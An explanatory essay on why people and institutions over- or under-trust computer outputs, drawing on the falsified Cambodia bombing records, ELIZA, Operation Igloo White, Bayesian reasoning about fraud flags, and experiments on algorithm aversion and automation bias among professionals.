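# The "computer is always right" problem: how computers lend authority to false claims and make them harder to challenge

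## What the claim says and when trust in a computer is unwarranted

The "computer is always right" problem is that people and institutions tend to trust a computer's output more than its accuracy justifies, and that a person has trouble getting a wrong output changed. An output is anything a computer system reports, such as a bank balance, a fingerprint match, an alarm, a risk score, a recommendation or an answer in words. People have complained about this problem for about as long as offices have used computers. Creative Computing's *The Computer Threat to Society* (1976) ranked the difficulty of correcting wrong charge-account and bank statements high among citizens' grievances. The consequences range from an overcharge to prison. In Britain, courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters based on figures from the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting system.

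### The Cambodia bombing records

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that while the United States secretly bombed Cambodia in 1969 and 1970, the Pentagon's computers held records of strikes somewhere else, and officials who read the reports believed them. Accounts of the Senate Armed Services Committee's July and August 1973 hearings on the bombing partly support his claim.

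Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017) describes how B-52 bombers took off for targets in South Vietnam and were redirected in flight. That afternoon a courier had brought a different set of targets to Major Hal Knight, who supervised the radar crews at Bien Hoa air base. His crews did the computations, prepared the computer input tapes and sent the new coordinates to the bombers. After the strike Knight burned every paper that showed the real locations, and the post-strike report gave the coordinates of the original targets in South Vietnam. According to the historian Carolyn Eisenberg, in *This Is Not Frivolous, Mr. Chairman*, the false information then entered the Pentagon computers, and Knight testified that he had helped to falsify the records of at least two dozen missions. The crews' computations had steered the bombs accurately into Cambodia, but the Pentagon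 computers stored locations that those bombs never hit.

The Air Force had to record the missions somewhere because it used its data on hours and missions flown to work out how much fuel and how many munitions and spare parts it needed. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security advisor, later called the arrangement "double bookkeeping".

Nixon had ordered both the raids and the secrecy, and Kissinger, the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a few leaders in Congress knew about the bombing, so they were not fooled. The Secretary of the Air Force and the service's Vice Chief of Staff did not know. TIME's *The World*, a report from August 1973, describes a top-secret memorandum of November 1969 that proposed strikes on cover targets to give the press "a credible story". Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had initialled it, though he continued to insist that he had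 approved only a special reporting procedure and no falsification. When the Senate committee asked in March 1973 for records of air operations in Cambodia, the Pentagon's answer mentioned no B-52 attack before May 1970. A bibliography of the war at Clemson University notes that the committee was annoyed to find that air-war figures it had received that spring were incomplete.

Weizenbaum's account therefore needs a qualification. A small group of officials made up the lie and used a computer reporting system to deceive a larger group. These accounts also don't show that anyone believed the records *because* they came from a computer. A typed ledger would have reached the same readers, and they might well have believed that too. The computer probably did add distance, since a reader in Washington saw a false coordinate in the same format as thousands of true ones, with no witness attached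 to it. *The New York Times* published an accurate report of the raids in May 1969, but the official version lasted another four years. Eisenberg writes that nothing came of the report.

It fell because a person talked. Knight's misgivings about the false reports had brought him two bad ratings and cost him a promotion, and he resigned from the Air Force. In December 1972 he wrote to a senator, and the letter reached a member of the Armed Services Committee. With the true papers burned, an auditor who compared the post-strike reports with the database would have found that they agreed. (Counts of the secret missions still vary: 3,630 in TIME, 3,695 in Eisenberg, 3,875 in Air & Space Forces Magazine.)

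### Weizenbaum's explanation

Weizenbaum came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote between 1964 and 1966. He tells the story in an introduction reprinted in the computing magazine Computers and People (1976). ELIZA analysed a typed English sentence and composed a reply according to a script. His best-known script parodied a Rogerian psychotherapist, who draws patients out largely by turning their own statements back to them. This role was easy to imitate because the program could keep a conversation going without any knowledge of the world.

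The reactions to ELIZA startled Weizenbaum. His secretary had watched him build the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some practising psychiatrists thought it could grow into a nearly automatic form of therapy, and one group imagined a computer system that handled several hundred patients an hour. Other people took ELIZA as proof that computers could now understand language in general, although Weizenbaum's paper had argued that no general solution was possible. He concluded that even educated audiences make "enormously exaggerated attributions" to a technology they do not understand. He thought this happened because most people's only model for a machine that does something intellectual is their own capacity to think. A person who could converse as ELIZA did could also do much more, so people assume the program can too.

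He then argued that some tasks should stay with humans whether or not a computer can perform them. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of the book, describes this as the difference between deciding, a calculation that a programmer can in principle automate, and choosing, which takes judgment.

The ELIZA stories support the "always right" claim less than they first appear to. They are anecdotes, and they concern how much people thought the program *understood* rather than how accurate they thought it was. A bank clerk can know that the ledger system understands nothing and still treat its total as final. Weizenbaum also held that the computer had reinforced pressures already at work in a technological society rather than created them, and he remarked that people had come to picture bureaucracies and universities, too, as machines that run by themselves.

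### Four separate propositions

The general complaint bundles together several statements, each of which could be true while the others are false:

1. People believe computer outputs beyond what the outputs merit.
2. Human checks fail to stop wrong outputs. A human check is a step at which a person may accept or reject an output before it takes effect.
3. People whom a wrong output harms find it harder to dispute than a person's word.
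4. The danger is greatest where nobody can undo the harm.

People sometimes obey computer outputs that they doubt, so obedience alone does not show belief. *Computer says no*, a Leiden doctoral thesis (Weggemans, 2025), has examples of both belief and doubt. A Belgian woman set out on a one-hour drive to Brussels, watched the road signs change from Dutch to French to German, slept in her car, and ended up in Zagreb. She seems to have trusted her navigation system. In Amsterdam, a group of cycling tourists rode into a motorway tunnel. One of them later told a television reporter that he had seen the red signs and thought he was not allowed in, but went in because the navigation showed a bicycle lane. Weggemans explains cases like the second through the concept of authority, meaning that a person complies without force or much argument because they recognise the other party as one to be listened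 to. If a caseworker carries out an output that she privately thinks is wrong, the human check has failed even though she did not believe the computer. A public campaign to make people more sceptical of computers would not help her, because she already doubts the output.

The statement about disputes compares computer outputs with decisions by human officials, and people who make it often forget the second half. Showing that wrong outputs are hard to correct is not enough, because wrong decisions by officials are hard to correct too. The comparison should measure contestability, which is an affected person's practical ability to learn the basis of an output, dispute it and have it changed. Creative Computing describes a typical case from the 1970s. A customer returns a purchase after ten days, but the store's system keeps the price on one monthly statement, and interest on the "unpaid" balance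 runs for about six months until someone reads one of the customer's letters. Meanwhile, a credit data bank may list the customer as delinquent, which can later block a car loan or a mortgage. The magazine mostly blamed companies for being poor go-betweens for the customer and the machine. It also told of an Illinois woman whose grandson ate her interest check from AT&T. When she wrote to the company, she got a prompt, good-humoured letter and a new check, which a newspaper considered worth a headline. The computer is still partly to blame in the store customer's case, because it allows a single wrong entry to reach lenders who have never dealt with the store.

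The point about irreversible harm is different because it concerns how much harm an error does, rather than how often errors happen. A store can refund interest, and a state can release a prisoner and pay compensation, though it cannot return the years, but no appeal can reverse a death. The extreme case is launch on warning, a policy of firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an incoming attack and before any warhead has landed. Science for the People's *Launch On Warning* quotes Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA, who expected that better components would still leave some chance of a malfunction: "I don't think the fate of the world should depend on computers." Someone could agree with him and still think that these computers are very reliable and that nobody overrates them.

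### Honest error and deliberate falsehood

In the Cambodia case, the system did what its keepers wanted, but most wrong outputs are unintended. They come from program bugs, bad data, faulty sensors or a clerk's typing mistake.

Operation Igloo White, another air campaign of the same war, makes a useful contrast. *We Defend Every Place*, the opening chapter of Paul Edwards's *The Closed World* (1996), describes the operation, which ran from 1967 to 1972 and cost close to $1 billion a year. The Air Force scattered thousands of sensors, disguised as twigs and animal droppings, along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. The sensors picked up engine noise, body heat and the scent of urine, and computers in Thailand turned the signals into moving shapes on a map and guided jets to the spot. The computers could also release the bombs while the pilot watched, and in most cases no American ever saw the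 target. Officials claimed that the campaign destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. But the guerrillas had learned to set off the sensors with tape-recorded truck noises and bags of urine, and many of the bombs fell on empty jungle. Reconnaissance planes rarely found wrecks by daylight, and officials said this was because the enemy had dragged them away overnight.

Someone lied in this case too, of course, namely the guerrillas with the tape recorders. The difference is that the technicians who ran the system had no reason to think that the signals on their screens were false. (Edwards suspects that the officials who published the totals were less innocent, and puts the figures down largely to military public relations.)

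System errors and deliberate lies need different remedies. Engineers can find a bug by testing, and they can measure how often a sensor mistakes a decoy for a truck. But testing the Pentagon's computers would not have revealed the Cambodia raids, because the computers stored and retrieved exactly what people had entered. An institution therefore can't rule out a lie by saying it has tested the system. Protection against lies has to come from outside the system: preserved original documents, witnesses who can speak without losing their careers, and a second source that the same officials do not control.

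### When belief is unwarranted

To judge whether people believe an output too much, we need to know roughly how much they should believe it. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, can be used to calculate this from the base rate, which is how common the reported thing is, and from how often the system reports it when it is present and when it is absent.

Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 accounts are fraudulent, a base rate of 1%. The bank's system flags 90 of the fraudulent accounts and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Its false alarm rate, the share of honest accounts it flags, is 5%.

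| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

A flag is right in 90 of 585 cases, or about 15%. As a formula:

P(fraud | flag) = P(flag | fraud) × P(fraud) / P(flag) = 0.90 × 0.01 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

The vendor of this system could truthfully advertise that it classifies about 95% of accounts correctly, since it gets 90 plus 9,405 of the 10,000 right. A manager who hears "95% accurate" and concludes that a flagged customer is 95% likely to be a fraudster overestimates the probability by a factor of six. In the sections that follow, "unwarranted credibility" means this kind of belief, which is stronger than the error rates and the base rate justify.

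The same system may deserve a lot of trust on one question and little on another. Only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged accounts are fraudulent, so an account without a flag is honest 99.9% of the time. A flag raises the probability of fraud from 1% to 15%, which is a good reason to open the file but not to freeze the account. That probability also depends on how common fraud is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts were fraudulent, the same system would flag 900 of them along with 450 honest ones, and two thirds of flagged accounts would be fraudulent. An error rate alone is therefore not enough to determine how much to trust an output. The Senate subcommittee that investigated Igloo White in 1971 used a rough version of this reasoning when it noticed that the truck kills claimed for the previous year greatly exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed to exist in all of North Vietnam.

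The same arithmetic applies to deliberate falsehood. An output is evidence only to the extent that the system would have reported something different if the facts had been different. For the secret missions, the database gave a location in South Vietnam whether the bombs had fallen there or in Cambodia, so its entries were no evidence of where they fell, however well the machines ran. The Pentagon nearly conceded this in its August 1973 report to Congress, which stated that people outside the secret "could not perceive a difference" between these missions and any others.

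A human check should improve on the 15%. Suppose an investigator examines each of the 585 flagged accounts using her own evidence, and is as accurate as the system, recognising 90% of the frauds and wrongly suspecting 5% of the honest customers. She would confirm about 81 of the 90 frauds and about 25 of the 495 false alarms, so about three in four of the accusations she confirmed would be right. This works only if her mistakes are independent of the system's. If she just reads each flag and signs, all 585 accusations go through and the figure is still 15%.

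Psychologists call the tendency behind that signature automation bias, which means following an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, quoted by Weggemans, describe the output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when the bank freezes one of the 495 honest accounts. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not report it, as when nobody checks the 10 fraudulent accounts that raised no flag. Omission errors are harder to notice afterwards because the customers the bank failed to investigate have no reason to complain.

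## Whether people believe a computer more than a person

The complaint that people trust computers too much is usually that they trust a computer more than they would a person. For example, a customer who would have argued with a clerk accepts the figure on the clerk's screen. Psychologists test this by giving everyone the same advice but telling some that it came from a person and others that it came from an algorithm. They call it algorithm appreciation when people give the advice more weight because they think it came from an algorithm, and algorithm aversion when people give it less weight for that reason, typically after seeing the algorithm make a mistake.

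*Credibility and Computing Technology*, a 1999 article by Shawn Tseng and B. J. Fogg, reviewed the early research. The experiments had found computers no more credible than human experts, and sometimes less, despite other writers' claims that people were "in awe" of computers and credited them with an "aura of objectivity".

The article treats credibility as a perception with two main parts. Trustworthiness is how truthful and unbiased a source seems, and expertise is how competent it seems. The article also divides credibility by origin. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions, such as that car salespeople bend the truth. Reputed credibility comes from third parties, surface credibility from appearance, and experienced credibility from use. The popular claim about computers mostly concerns presumed credibility, which may not last once people start using the system.

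### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran some of the most direct tests. In the first, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier participants' estimates, and the others read that it was the average of those estimates. The researchers then measured how far each person moved:

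weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A score of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human label. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would revise the guess to 152 under the algorithm label and 149 under the human label. The two averages were 0.42 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d).

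The result held on less mechanical questions. When 215 people forecast the chart positions of pop songs, they gave advice a weight of 0.37 if it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.21 if it was labelled as coming from other people. When 286 people predicted how a stranger would rate a potential date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26 (d = 0.44). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give the advice labelled as human 14 percentage points more weight, but people had given the advice labelled as an algorithm's about 11 points more.

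In a later experiment with 403 people, 88% chose to stake a bonus on a statistical model's estimate rather than another participant's. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66% chose the model. The difference suggests that some of the apparent distrust of machines is just confidence in oneself.

In most of these experiments, the human adviser was an anonymous member of the public or an average of many, whereas in a hospital or a courtroom the alternative to the computer is a professional. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) cites studies in which people gave more weight to experts' forecasts than to algorithms'. Logg and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. They object that nobody knows how much weight a single doctor's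 advice deserves, so it is unclear what to conclude from such results. That is a fair reason not to call the patients irrational, but the results still count against the idea that people believe a computer over *any* person.

### After people see a mistake

In those experiments, people decided how far to trust the algorithm without first learning how accurate it was. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, with 2,367 participants, of what happens when people do learn this. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done, using eight facts about each student. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. One group first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate their own were, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.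 Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on the model's later forecasts or their own.

The model was more accurate in all five studies. On the business-student task, the human forecasters' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's, and on a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers, it was nearly twice as large. Even so, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, in all four studies that varied this. Take the participants who saw both forecasters and compare them with those who never saw the model. The published test statistics convert to a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing the model and rejecting it in the first study, and between 0.12 and 0.23 in the other three. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both had watched the model beat the human. (In one airline study the effect was not statistically significant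 among those people alone, but it was in a repeat with 1,036 participants.)

In the first study, watching the model forecast lowered people's confidence in it. People with no experience of either forecaster rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had watched only the model rated it at 2.49, about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

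Readers often take this work as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general, a reading Logg and colleagues complain about. Participants who had not watched the model had *more* confidence in it than in the human, so both sets of experiments suggest that people start out favoring the algorithm. After watching the model, participants were about equally confident in both forecasters, and most people with equal confidence bet on the human. So someone can rate a machine as no less accurate than herself and still prefer not to rely on it.

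Errors don't always put people off, though. Logg and colleagues mention earlier work on logic problems in which people agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than from a human, even after seeing the system make mistakes. *Credibility and Computing Technology* cites a study in which error rates as high as 30% did not make users dismiss a car navigation system, but suggests that users would completely reject a cash machine with a similar error rate.

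### Professionals

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice written by human experts, but the researchers told some physicians that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The advice was accurate for six X-rays and wrong for two.

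The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on the study's quality scale when it was labelled as coming from an AI. The other doctors' ratings did not differ significantly. The label did not significantly change how often either group's final diagnosis was right, so there was no clear sign that the radiologists relied less on the advice they rated lower. A modest effect on diagnoses remains possible, since the result for the other doctors was not far from the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08).

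Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's because they ignored so much of it. Expertise seems to remove the tendency to trust an algorithm more than a person, at least partly because experts discount advice from both.

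Judges in Kentucky often overruled a computer tool that the law required them to consult. Weggemans says a 2011 statute made judges look at a risk score, an estimate of whether a defendant would flee or reoffend, before deciding whether to hold the defendant until trial. According to the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, judges would have released 90% of defendants without asking for money if they had followed the tool, but they did so in less than a third of cases. After a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the law. In a survey, judges generally believed that their own judgment was more accurate than the tool's.

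According to Weggemans, the tool lacked authority because the judges did not feel that its judgment deserved more weight than their own. It is not clear that they were right to reject its recommendations, since another analysis of the Kentucky data found that judges were more likely to override the tool and impose harsher bond conditions on Black defendants than on similar white defendants.

### What the pooled studies find

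Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, tend to find slight aversion to AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 effects from 76,142 participants in two decades of experiments on consumers' responses to AI, and found that people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans on average (d = −0.21). If the responses follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person in the AI condition would respond more favourably than a randomly chosen person in the human condition about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Zehnle and colleagues also argue that the resistance depends heavily on context, changes quickly, and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

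*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in Psychological Bulletin, tries to explain the conflicting results. It proposes that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not need to be tailored to an individual. If either condition fails, they tend to prefer a human. MIT Sloan says the analysis covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants, and gives forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting as examples of tasks where people tend to prefer the AI.

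Good evidence that an AI performs better can apparently outweigh patients' wish for a human medical provider, at least in a hypothetical choice. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge claimed in an influential 2019 paper that people always prefer a human provider. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed the data and found this preference only where the human and the AI had equal records. Participants who knew that the AI performed better clearly preferred it.

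The evidence on matters of taste is mixed. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) write that consumers generally hesitate to use algorithms for tasks that seem subjective, but the participants in the dating experiment preferred the algorithm. This may be because they were predicting a stranger's taste, and the alternative to the algorithm was 48 other strangers who did not know the person on the date the way a friend who recommends a book knows the reader.

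Much of this literature is about what customers and patients like, which is only part of the question here. A patient can prefer a human doctor and still believe every number on the laboratory printout. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 943 effects from 327 marketing studies, similarly concludes that customers may be sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms but still value their performance. An average d of −0.21 is therefore weak evidence about whether a manager would believe a fraud alert over an employee's denial.

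### Why a machine might seem more believable

One proposed reason people believe computers more than people is that they expect machines not to make mistakes. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it err, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might make errors. The explanation raised their trust even when that trust was unwarranted.

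Dietvorst and colleagues measured this expectation. In their largest study, participants with no experience expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 airline rankings exactly right, but it got 6. Such high expectations can explain both why people trust a model at first and why they lose that trust, because an ordinary error disappoints people more when they expect more. But the participants also expected a human to get about 17 exactly right, and the human got 2. On this measure, they overestimated the human more than the model, by a factor of more than seven compared with five.

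The expectation doesn't fully explain the aversion either. Even after seeing the model err, participants thought it more likely than a human to give a perfect answer. But they rated humans as better at learning from mistakes. According to Vedantam's radio report *Why We Judge Algorithmic Mistakes More Harshly Than Human Mistakes*, Dietvorst traces the bias to this belief. If people think that a human will correct an error and an algorithm will repeat it, one visible error counts more against the algorithm than against the human.

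Computers might also be convincing because they give precise numbers, since "163 pounds" sounds more like a measurement than "about 160." Precision cannot explain the weight-guessing result, because both groups saw the same figure. It may matter more in ordinary life, where a person would probably round.

A computer's supposed neutrality is part of its trustworthiness, which is one component of credibility. A computer has no motive of its own to mislead a customer, although its owner may have one. *Credibility and Computing Technology* gives the example of a travel kiosk that lists only restaurants that pay its owner, which damages its credibility once travellers notice. The guessing experiments provide little evidence about neutrality because the human advisers had no reason to lie about a man's weight. A better test would compare a computer with a person who has an obvious interest in the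 answer.

Weggemans offers a different explanation, in which people may defer to a computer without thinking it is accurate. He draws on the idea of a script from psychology, a stored sequence of actions for a familiar situation. Someone who enters a restaurant, for example, finds a table and looks at the menu without having to work out what to do. A uniform, a title or a confident manner can similarly set off a script for complying with authority, and Weggemans argues that devices can supply such cues too. He cites an experiment in which a picture of a physician on the screen of a diabetes aid increased younger participants' trust in its advice, but not older participants'.

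He applies the idea to the US government's terrorist watch list. The list stopped an airline pilot named James Robinson from boarding his own plane, although he was certified to carry a gun in the cockpit. Airline employees refused to board federal air marshals whose names resembled those of suspects, and some flights left without a marshal. Some security professionals admitted that following the output went against their own judgment.

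The government backed both the watch list and the Kentucky risk score, but airline staff obeyed the list and judges overruled the score. Institutional backing alone evidently does not determine whether people defer to a computer. A judge has formal authority to disagree and a professional opinion of her own, while an employee at a boarding gate has little of either. The employee may also fear the consequences of letting a real suspect on board, and would be expected to obey the same order from a supervisor by telephone. Scripts can therefore explain why people treat a computer *like* an official, but this is not evidence that they believe a computer more than an official.

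### The evacuation robot

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which a robot guided 26 volunteers to a meeting room, navigating badly for half of them. Minutes later the researchers set off artificial smoke and a fire alarm, and the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit instead of the door the volunteers had come in through. All 26 followed it, including the 13 who had seen it navigate badly. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered.

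This seems to contradict what Dietvorst and colleagues found, but the situations differ. Their participants could easily use their own forecasts instead, and had time to think about 10 or 15 scored examples. The volunteers in the smoke had to decide quickly, with only one bad experience to go on. *Credibility and Computing Technology* reports that people find computers more credible in unfamiliar situations, and an alarm in a strange building is one. The volunteers may also have assumed that researchers would not lead them into real danger.

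However, the experiment did not include a human guide. Twenty-six people might also have followed a person in a safety vest who had got lost on the way to the meeting room. The result is good evidence that people will follow a machine they have reason to doubt, but no evidence that they would have doubted a person more.

### Believed more, but not necessarily too much

People believe a computer more than a person in some situations, but not as a general rule. They tend to give the computer more weight when the question has a factual answer, they lack expertise, they have not seen the computer err, and the other judgment comes from an anonymous member of the public. The preference shrinks or reverses when the other judgment is an expert's or their own, when the decision depends on their individual circumstances, or when they have watched the computer make mistakes. Many of the computer outputs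 that institutions use meet most of the conditions that favor the computer. For example, a clerk who reads an account balance has usually not seen the system's past errors and may know the customer only as a name.

People who trust a computer more than a person may still trust it too little. In a further experiment by Logg and colleagues, 671 people estimated a quantity and then received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved their estimates about halfway towards the person's advice and nearly all the way towards the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's advice and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's.

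## How a wrong output gets past the person checking it

People who trust algorithms too little on average can still approve outputs that are wrong. Institutions usually guard against errors by having a clerk, caseworker or doctor check each output and decide whether to reject it. To stop an error, that person has to notice that something is wrong, look for other evidence, work out the right answer and then make the effort to change the record.

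When a radiologist reads a mammogram (a breast X-ray) with an AI system's rating already on her screen, she sees an answer before she has formed one, and her judgement tends to drift towards it. She also has less reason to search the rest of the image, and if the system marked nothing, she may hardly search at all. Agreeing with the system takes one click, but to disagree she has to choose another rating, and she may have to explain to a colleague why she overruled the system. The check can fail at each of these points even if she knows that the system makes mistakes.

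Researchers first studied automation bias in aviation. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was reliable but not perfect. The students with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report (omission errors) and followed its wrong instructions (commission errors), even though other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it.

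### The pull of the computer's answer

Anchoring is psychologists' term for the drift towards an initial figure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with predictions from a working AI system. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

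In a statistical model of the second round, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44. An expert who first said 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would settle at roughly 29%. Moving toward the AI's prediction can be reasonable, since averaging two estimates of similar quality tends to improve on both. The AI did reduce the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. But poor AI predictions also pulled the experts' estimates toward them, though less strongly.

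Anchoring can change a decision even if the expert doesn't adopt the AI's figure. One common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so raising an estimate from 20% to 29% changes the verdict on a sample from unsuitable to suitable. Rosbach and colleagues counted an assessment as right if it was on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert switched to the same side as the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 amount to an automation bias rate of about 7%, in line with the 6–11% found in earlier studies of other medical fields.

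The experts worked against a ten-second countdown on half the images. The countdown did not change how often they abandoned a right answer (19 times with it and 19 without), but it increased their average error in those cases from 19 percentage points to 28. Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people sometimes change their minds when they repeat a difficult estimate after two weeks. The experts never made a second unassisted estimate, which would have helped measure how often that happened.

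### Looking less

Anchoring can affect a checker who examines all the evidence, but a checker may also examine less of it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study of radiologists using AI. When the AI missed a cancer, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%. They also fixed their eyes on the images less often and for shorter periods. Many of them therefore probably passed over the tumour rather than inspecting it and judging it harmless.

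*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) notes that searching through images or long texts is tiring, and that tired users may review only what the AI has highlighted. Highlighting makes a false alarm fairly easy to check, because a radiologist can look at the circled spot and see whether anything is there. It doesn't help her find a missed tumour, because she would have to read the whole of an unmarked image to verify that it is clear, and that is the work the system was meant to save her.

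### The cost of disagreeing

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when rejecting an output takes extra work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment. Each of 2,784 online workers in the United States looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether the figure given with each table was correct. They believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and knew which were wrong. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, and the other half also had to type in the right one.

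The participants who had to type in a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the participants' characteristics. So the extra work made people more reluctant to object without making them less accurate overall. But a procedure that slightly improves accuracy can still do harm if one kind of mistake is much more serious than the other, such as when rejecting a correct output wastes five minutes of a clerk's time but accepting a wrong one deprives a family of its benefits.

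The kind of error mattered far more than the typing. Participants caught 82% of the errors that resembled spelling mistakes, such as a confusion of two digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. One table contained a correct figure, but seeing why it was correct took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

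Participants spent about 55 seconds on a table whether its figure was right or wrong, so the wrong figures do not seem to have slowed them down. It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people lost confidence in a model after seeing it err, but the researchers had shown them the true results, whereas someone checking emissions figures has to find each error herself before it can lower her confidence.

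Attitudes to AI made some difference. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey about AI a week or more earlier, and those with a less favourable view of it missed fewer errors and were more accurate. But they also rejected more correct figures.

### How many errors survive

The number of errors that get through a check depends on how many outputs there are, how often they are wrong and how often the checker notices:

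surviving errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − chance of detection)

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. A reader who catches 80% of the errors lets 10 through, while a reader who catches 40% lets 30 through.

A more accurate system can let more errors through if the person checking it becomes less careful. If an upgrade halves the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, but the checker now catches 40% of errors instead of 80%, 15 errors get through in every 1,000 outputs, up from 10. To let no more errors through than before, the upgrade would have to cut the error rate to a third of its original level.

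The chance of detection also varies so much with the type of error that a single figure would be misleading. At the rates Beck and colleagues measured, checkers would miss 9 of 50 digit errors and about 35 of 50 errors about the reporting rules. A manager who tested the staff with planted typing mistakes would conclude that the check worked well, but would learn little about the errors most likely to get past it.

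Adding a second reader helps if the two make their mistakes independently. If each catches 80% of 50 errors, only 2 get past both. But if both see the same wrong output before they form a view, they are likely to miss the same errors. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers may overstate the quality of their work, because the same suggestion may have influenced all of them.

The formula leaves out the mistakes that an overly suspicious checker adds by rejecting correct outputs. In the example, 950 of the 1,000 outputs are correct. A checker who rejects 5% of these creates about 48 new mistakes, nearly as many as the 50 the system made. Telling staff to be more sceptical therefore has a drawback, especially when errors are rare.

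### Whether experts are less affected

Ziadeh and Knoche argue that much of the evidence for strong automation bias comes from people who had no reason to do the task well. They reviewed studies of explainable AI systems, which show users reasons for their recommendations. Nine of the studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine had recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and asked them about matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers want to finish quickly and move on to the next job. Two more studies used people with relevant training, but on tasks that were not part of their work.

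The other three, which found much weaker evidence, and the four that did not find automation bias all studied experts on realistic tasks. (The subgroups add up to ten studies rather than nine, so these counts are approximate.) Ziadeh and Knoche note that task difficulty may also explain the difference, because most of the studies that found automation bias asked for predictions, and people rely on a system more when the task is difficult.

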